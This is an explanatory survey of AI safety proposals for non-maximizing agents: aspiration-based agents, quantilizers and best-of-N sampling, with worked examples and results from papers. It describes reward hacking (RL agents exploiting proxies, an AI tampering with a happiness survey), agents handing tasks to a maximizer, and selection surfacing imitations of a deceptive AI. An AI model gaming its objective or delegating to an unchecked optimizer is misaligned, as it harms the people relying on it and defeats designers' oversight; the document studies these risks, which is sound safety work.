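Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, argues in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (updated 2024) that a powerful AI should not optimize anything, because nobody can formalize welfare well enough to make optimizing it safe. Heitzig and several collaborators have designed "aspiration-based" agents, which try to bring the expected total of some measured quantity to a given level or into a given range. Unlike a threshold, an aspiration can have an upper limit. For the pink car, it might be a success probability between 0.94 and 0.96, which rules out the plan that reaches 0.99999999. Heitzig says the probability has to be well below 100 percent, because otherwise the agent would be back to maximizing its chance of success.

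*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for agents that aim at a target level. Suppose an agent has a single move, a target of 4, and two actions worth 0 and 10. It takes the action worth 10 with probability 0.4, so its expected total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

When an agent takes several actions, it subtracts what it has already received from its target. If the target is 4 and the first action yields 1 for certain, the agent then aims for 3. When the result of an action depends on chance, the agent adjusts the remaining target to what is still possible. Suppose the first action yields nothing but leads, with equal probability, to a good position, where the agent can collect anything from 0 to 10, or a poor one, where it can collect anything from 0 to 6. Before the first action, the expected total can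 be anything from 0 to 8, and the target of 4 is halfway along that range. The agent therefore aims for the halfway point wherever it lands, 5 in the good position and 3 in the poor one, which average to 4. Dima and colleagues prove that if the original target is attainable, every later target will be too, and the agent will meet the original one in expectation.

The method also handles several quantities at once. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. An ordinary reinforcement learner would need a single reward that weighs fruit against money. The aspiration specifies which combinations are acceptable, so the agent never has to merge the quantities into one score.

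An agent that keeps to an exact level may have to fail on purpose. If the ordinary brush would succeed 99 times in 100 and the ceiling on the chance of success is 0.96, the agent has to deliberately leave the car unpainted about three times in 100. Bradley objected that satisficing *permits* someone to prevent a better outcome, and here the rule can require it. Dima and colleagues partly answer this objection by not assuming that more of the measured quantity is better. A household that needs ten apples loses nothing if its robot brings ten instead of fifty. The answer is weaker when the quantity is the chance of doing what the user asked.

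A target level does not by itself prevent an agent from handing its task to a maximizer. If doing so is worth 10, an agent with a target of 4 may do it four times in ten and take an action worth 0 the rest of the time, which averages 4.

### Using the leftover freedom

An agent can usually hit a target in many ways. Suppose it also has actions worth 3 and 5. Tossing a coin between them gives an expected total of 4, just as the gamble on 0 and 10 does, but the variance is 1 instead of 24. That difference can matter a great deal. For example, a heating system that is supposed to average 20 degrees could meet that target by tossing a coin between 0 and 40.

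The algorithm allows for such considerations because, with one measured quantity, the agent may choose a candidate action by any criterion and then mix in a counteracting action with just enough probability to bring the average back to the target. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria, including low variance. An agent that prefers low variance may still be optimizing rather than satisficing, since it could give up some expected value for less variance and search for the best combination of the two. Another criterion is closeness to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. A third is low "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it malfunctioned or tried to. An agent that avoids states with high disordering potential avoids some kinds of power.

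Dima and colleagues warn against minimizing any of these measures, because that would reintroduce optimization. Their agent instead adds the measures into a penalty and chooses actions at random, with lower-penalty actions more likely. They also regard random choice among adequate actions as a safety measure in itself, since a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

These criteria probably do more for safety than the target does. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers any rule that looks only at expected values, including one that selects options at level 4. An agent that also considers disordering potential or human habits uses other information, so the theorem no longer applies automatically. Its safety then depends on whether the criteria identify the right dangers.

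The guarantee also depends on the agent's world model. Dima and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that no state ever recurs, and that the agent can fully observe the state and knows the probability of each result of each action. If those probabilities are wrong, the expected total can miss the target, and the safety criteria cannot cover harms that the model leaves out. The algorithm needs reference policies to work out which totals are attainable. With a single quantity, these are the policies that maximize and minimize it, so the agent has to compute the maximizing policy even though it does not have to follow it. Dima and colleagues report preliminary experiments with one quantity, which suggest that an agent could learn the reference policies by trial and error instead of calculating them from a known model.

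Commenters on Heitzig's agenda doubted that maximization is the real problem. One argued that a highly capable agent whose goals differ from ours is dangerous whether or not it maximizes, and that a world of 10 percent paperclips and 90 percent other things we don't care about is no better than a world of paperclips. Heitzig replied that people might survive if an AI turned only a tenth of the world into paperclips. Heitzig also accepts that powerful non-maximizing agents can do great harm, and so wants to limit any single agent's power as well. Another commenter thought that any coherent agent must be maximizing some utility function. One can describe any fixed program this way, by giving a score of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. But this function is derived from the behaviour, while the danger Heitzig has in mind comes from a search that starts with a function and looks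 for its highest value.

### Language models told to hold a target

Today's language models don't run Dima and colleagues' algorithm, but a user can ask them to keep something at a given level. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple simulations with ten runs of 100 steps each. In one simulation, both models largely succeeded in keeping a quantity near a target. They chose how much of a resource to consume at each step while random fluctuations pushed the quantity up or down. When it was too high, the right response was to consume nothing and wait.

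They did much worse with two such quantities, each with a target of 100. In one run GPT-4o mini began well, but from step 42 it kept adding to a quantity that was already above its target. The excess was 37 by step 51 and 227 by step 100. In another run, starting at step 31, it consumed 15 units of one quantity, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with few interruptions, until it consumed 325 units in a single step. That quantity ended 10,978 above its target, and the other ended 3 above.

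Another simulation had no upper targets, but each additional unit of a good was worth less than the one before, so keeping two goods in balance worked better than favoring one. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same good at every step from the eleventh on, and finished with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. An explicit hint about balance improved performance but did not prevent such failures. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini finished with 125 of one good and 1,105 of the other.

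Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate types of failure and report no overall scores, so the numbers don't show how often the models overshoot. Both models are far weaker than current ones. The failures may come from a learned habit of maximizing, or from the models copying their own recent answers instead of following the instructions. The run that climbed in steps of five looks more like the continuation of a number series than an attempt to get more of something. In a later abstract for *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose also lean towards copying, though they can't explain why the runaway behaviour appears only with more than one objective. The models could see their earlier answers throughout, although the task didn't require it. Hiding those answers would help separate the two explanations, since a model that was only copying itself should then stop overshooting.

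## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the better actions

A threshold doesn't specify how an agent picks among the actions that meet it. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for this in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. The designers supply a base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that they consider fairly safe, which might reflect how likely a human would be to perform each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from that part at random, using the base distribution's weights. Taylor calls this agent a *q*-quantilizer. At *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximizer limited to the actions in the base distribution.

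The rule resembles the percentile version of satisficing that Bradley discussed, but it avoids his objection about counting alternatives because it weights actions by probability. Splitting "sit still" into two postures also splits its probability between them, so the agent is no more likely to sit still than before.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The crash is a hidden cost, meaning harm from the agent's actions that its utility function doesn't count. Taylor's main result limits such costs even when the designers can't say what they are.

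### The bound on hidden cost

Let *D(a)* be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution, and *Q(a)* the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. It gives the other actions a probability of 0. (An action that straddles the cut-off keeps part of its weight.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

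*Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q*

Multiplying both sides by the action's hidden cost, which is never negative, and adding up over all actions gives the guarantee:

*expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution*

On average, a 0.1-quantilizer can do at most ten times as much harm as sampling from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. The designers only have to be right that sampling from the base distribution does little harm on average, without knowing which actions are harmful.

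An invented example shows how this works. Suppose designers ask an AI to raise measured happiness, and its base distribution contains three kinds of plan:

| Plan | Base probability | Utility | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 10 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 20 | 0 |
| Tampering with the survey | 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 |

The top tenth of this distribution consists of the good plans and the tampering, so a 0.1-quantilizer tampers one time in a hundred and otherwise picks a good plan. Net value is utility minus hidden cost:

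| Agent | Chance of tampering | Expected utility | Expected hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.1% | 11.08 | 1 | 10.08 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 20.8 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10% | 28 | 100 | −72 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

A satisficer with a threshold of 15 may choose either a good plan or the tampering, and its rule doesn't make tampering unlikely. The 0.1-quantilizer beats the maximizer, but it beats plain imitation by only 0.72. If *q* falls below about 0.093, the quantilizer does worse than the base distribution. As with Gans's three answers, we can't identify the best setting from the agent's own score.

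### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the most expected utility of any rule that keeps expected hidden cost within 1/*q* times the base level, wherever the hidden costs lie. If a rule makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution, it breaks this limit when that action carries all the cost. Every acceptable rule must therefore keep the probability of each action *a* at or below a cap of *D(a)/q*. A *q*-quantilizer maximizes expected utility under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

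One can also read the theorem as describing a game against an adversary. The agent's utility function estimates true value with a small average error across the base distribution. The agent announces its rule for choosing actions, and the adversary then assigns the errors to do the most harm. If the agent always takes one particular action, the adversary can concentrate the error on that action, and the rarer the action is in the base distribution, the larger that error can be.

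Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates both theorems and infers that if an agent may take actions outside the base distribution, its possible loss has no limit, because people's ordinary behaviour provides no evidence about actions that people never take. The same problem affects many methods that maximize a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to human behaviour. When there are very many possible actions, each has a tiny base probability, yet such a method may still settle on a single one.

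Goodhart's law suggests that real errors, which no adversary places, collect among the highest-scoring actions. In the happiness example, an agent that discarded the top 0.1 percent before choosing from the rest of the top tenth would never tamper, and would have a net value of 20. The theorem doesn't justify this, because its adversary could just as well have attached the harm to the good plans. Designers who know something about where their proxy fails can therefore do better than a quantilizer. Taylor's rule is for designers who know only that the base distribution is fairly safe.

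### Handing the task to a maximizer

A satisficer may build a maximizer to do its job, but MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution gives delegation to a maximizer a very low probability. For example, if the base distribution is modeled on human planners who would hand the task to a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000.

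The protection depends entirely on dangerous actions being rare in the base distribution. If that distribution comes from engineers who set up a powerful optimizer for one task in twenty, and this plan scores higher than any other, a 0.05-quantilizer will choose that plan every time. Quantilizing also isn't reflectively stable by the standard of expected utility, because, as *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* points out, a random mixture of actions can be optimal only if every action in it is optimal.

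### Finding a safe base distribution

Human behaviour is the obvious source for a base distribution, but nobody can write down the probability of every action a person might take. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers using a language model trained on human writing. The designers would prompt the model many times to describe how a good person would accomplish the task, then keep one of the best answers.

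Jermyn describes several ways this could go wrong. The model might imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good. Asking for an unusually capable person improves the answers, but such a person could also do more damage, as would a biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics more likely. Strong selection favours answers that are improbable under the model, and some of these might come from an imitation of a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

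A commenter replied that when a language model's ordinary output is safe and the task doesn't need much selection, quantilizing is meant to be safer than other ways of getting good results, not to make the model itself safer. This seems right, but it considerably narrows the use of quantilizers. A 0.01-quantilizer would very rarely choose a plan that only one person in a billion would think of, whether the plan would cure a disease or cause a catastrophe.

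Taylor's paper also describes "targeted-impact" quantilization, a variant meant to capture more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in harm. According to MIRI, the designers would require the agent to have low impact only within a specified domain. Jermyn could not see how this differed from ordinary quantilizing, since the final condition looked the same.

A model that predicts one person's actions with near certainty creates a different problem, because it leaves a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. The designers could vary the circumstances slightly, for example by reordering a list of options, and collect the different choices. The variation would then come partly from the designers' method, and they would need some reason to think it safe.

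### Repeated choices

A small chance of harm adds up when an agent chooses many times. If the AI in the happiness example makes 100 independent choices at *q* = 0.1, the chance that it tampers at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Under the base distribution, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. If each tampering does separate damage, the expected total damage is still ten times the base level. But if a single tampering ruins the whole project, the project has about a 63 percent chance of being ruined.

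Some harms come only from a particular combination of choices, and quantilizing each choice separately can make a sequence of *n* choices up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share each minute, with the two equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as a program. No single trade can become more than twice as likely, but a sequence of a million trades could encode a dangerous program that random trading would essentially never produce.

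Quantilizing once over whole sequences restores the factor of 1/*q* for every combination. This would protect against the trading accident, but it doesn't help in the happiness example, where the guarantee only limits the chance of tampering to ten times 9.5 percent, or 95 percent. The actual chance would be over three quarters, because one tampering adds so much utility that most of the top-ranked sequences contain one.

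### Side effects and hidden benefits

The guarantee is also weak if ordinary actions have large, unpredictable effects. Suppose half of all actions do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden harm. A person who acts normally breaks even on average. A quantilizer keeps only the actions with the highest visible scores, and if most of these happen to be harmful, it loses the benefits that used to balance the harm. The bound on hidden cost still holds, but it rules out very little because it is based on the average harm of 500, not counting the benefits. MIRI lists this as a problem that needs further investigation.

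Carey works out how the guarantee changes when actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. If the benefits have a known upper limit, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, though a weaker one, because hidden benefits in the base distribution can mask hidden harms. If the harms have a limit but the benefits don't, either maximizing or plain imitation gives the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. To prove this, Carey considers one action that is more likely under the agent's policy than under the base distribution, and another that is less likely. If the first carries a huge hidden harm and the second a balancing benefit, the two cancel out under the base distribution, but the agent's expected loss can be arbitrarily large.

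A defender could reserve quantilizers for narrow tasks in which people's actions have few unintended good effects to lose. That reply is plausible for a robot that sorts parcels, but much less so for an AI that promotes happiness, because nearly everything people do has side effects on happiness.

### Early tests

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adapts the idea to agents that sometimes observe a false reward. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a set level, and stays there. The paper proves that this agent loses little on average if only a small fraction of states give false readings.

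Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations, using three simulated tasks with proxies that a learning program could exploit:

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay upright and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

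Each quantilizer ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and learned to imitate only the best of them, with values of *q* from 0.5 down to 0.01. The experiments compared the quantilizers with a program that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy. The reinforcement learners exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learners on the true goal.

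The results against plain imitation were less impressive. The 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat it in Hopper, but quantilizers with larger *q* gained little there, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory suggests nearly the reverse, because only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. The small number of examples may be part of the reason, since the best 1 percent of demonstrations comes to about 38 in Hopper but only about four in Video Pinball.

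### A few bits of optimization

Another objection is that a quantilizer is just an ordinary optimizer with a short output. Suppose a perfect optimizer may send only *n* bits, enough to pick one of 2ⁿ strategies. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the best *n*-bit strategy has a base probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a similar *q* must do about as well. Conversely, the optimizer could use its bits to pick one entry from a list of roughly 2ⁿ random samples from the base distribution. The list probably includes a strategy from the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the optimizer can match the quantilizer. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 corresponds to an optimizer with about ten bits. Critics who doubt that limiting a superintelligent AI's output would make it safe therefore see no reason to trust a quantilizer.

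The two agents are equivalent in how much utility they obtain, but the hidden harm they may cause depends on what the bits choose between. Ten bits are enough to pick one of about a thousand computer programs, which can be dangerous if any of those programs is, but using them to pick one of a thousand ordinary human plans is much less worrying. The objection is therefore strong against a base distribution over short programs but mostly doesn't apply to Taylor's human-like distribution.

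### Best-of-N sampling in language models

Best-of-N sampling, a common way to improve a language model's answers, also chooses the best of a list of samples. The model writes *N* answers to a prompt, a separate program scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. An answer can win only if the model writes it at least once. If its base probability is *p*, its chance of being chosen is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, a bound used in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). That bound is never more than *Np*, so expected hidden cost is at most *N* times the base level. This limit on hidden cost has the same form as the quantilizer's, with *N* in place of 1/*q*.

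Best-of-N gains less expected utility than a quantilizer under the same limit. With ten samples, the AI in the happiness example tampers about 1 percent of the time, just like the 0.1-quantilizer. But about 35 percent of the time all ten samples are ordinary plans, so expected utility is only 17.3. Net value is about 7.4, which is worse than the quantilizer's 10.8 and worse than a single sample from the base distribution.

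Experiments with language models also show that more selection can make answers worse. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which quality fell when *N* went above 16. The training labels in that work had 25 percent noise, about the level of disagreement among human raters. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

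*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that best-of-N is weak because scorers are accurate only on typical answers, and proposes penalizing atypical ones. This helps in the happiness example, where the proxy fails on a rare plan, but it doesn't help when the proxy fails on common plans.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the two cases using a calculation with five possible answers. The most common answer has a base probability of 0.5 and a true reward of 0. The average true reward across all five is 0.3085. Proxy A overrates the two rarest answers, while Proxy B gives the most common answer the highest score, 0.9. Under Proxy A, best-of-N first raises true reward to about 0.68, but too much selection lowers it towards 0.1. Under Proxy B, it lowers true reward from the start, to about 0.18 with two samples.

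Wahi also considers a method that can shift probabilities only within a fixed limit, as a simple stand-in for changing a model's prompt. Under Proxy B, this method lowers true reward to about 0.042, even though it makes no answer more than twice as likely as before. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 reaches a true reward of 0.79 under Proxy A, but under Proxy B it gives the worthless answer every time. Taylor's theorem still holds, but it only caps the quantilizer's hidden cost at a multiple of the base distribution's, and here the base distribution gives the worthless answer half the time.
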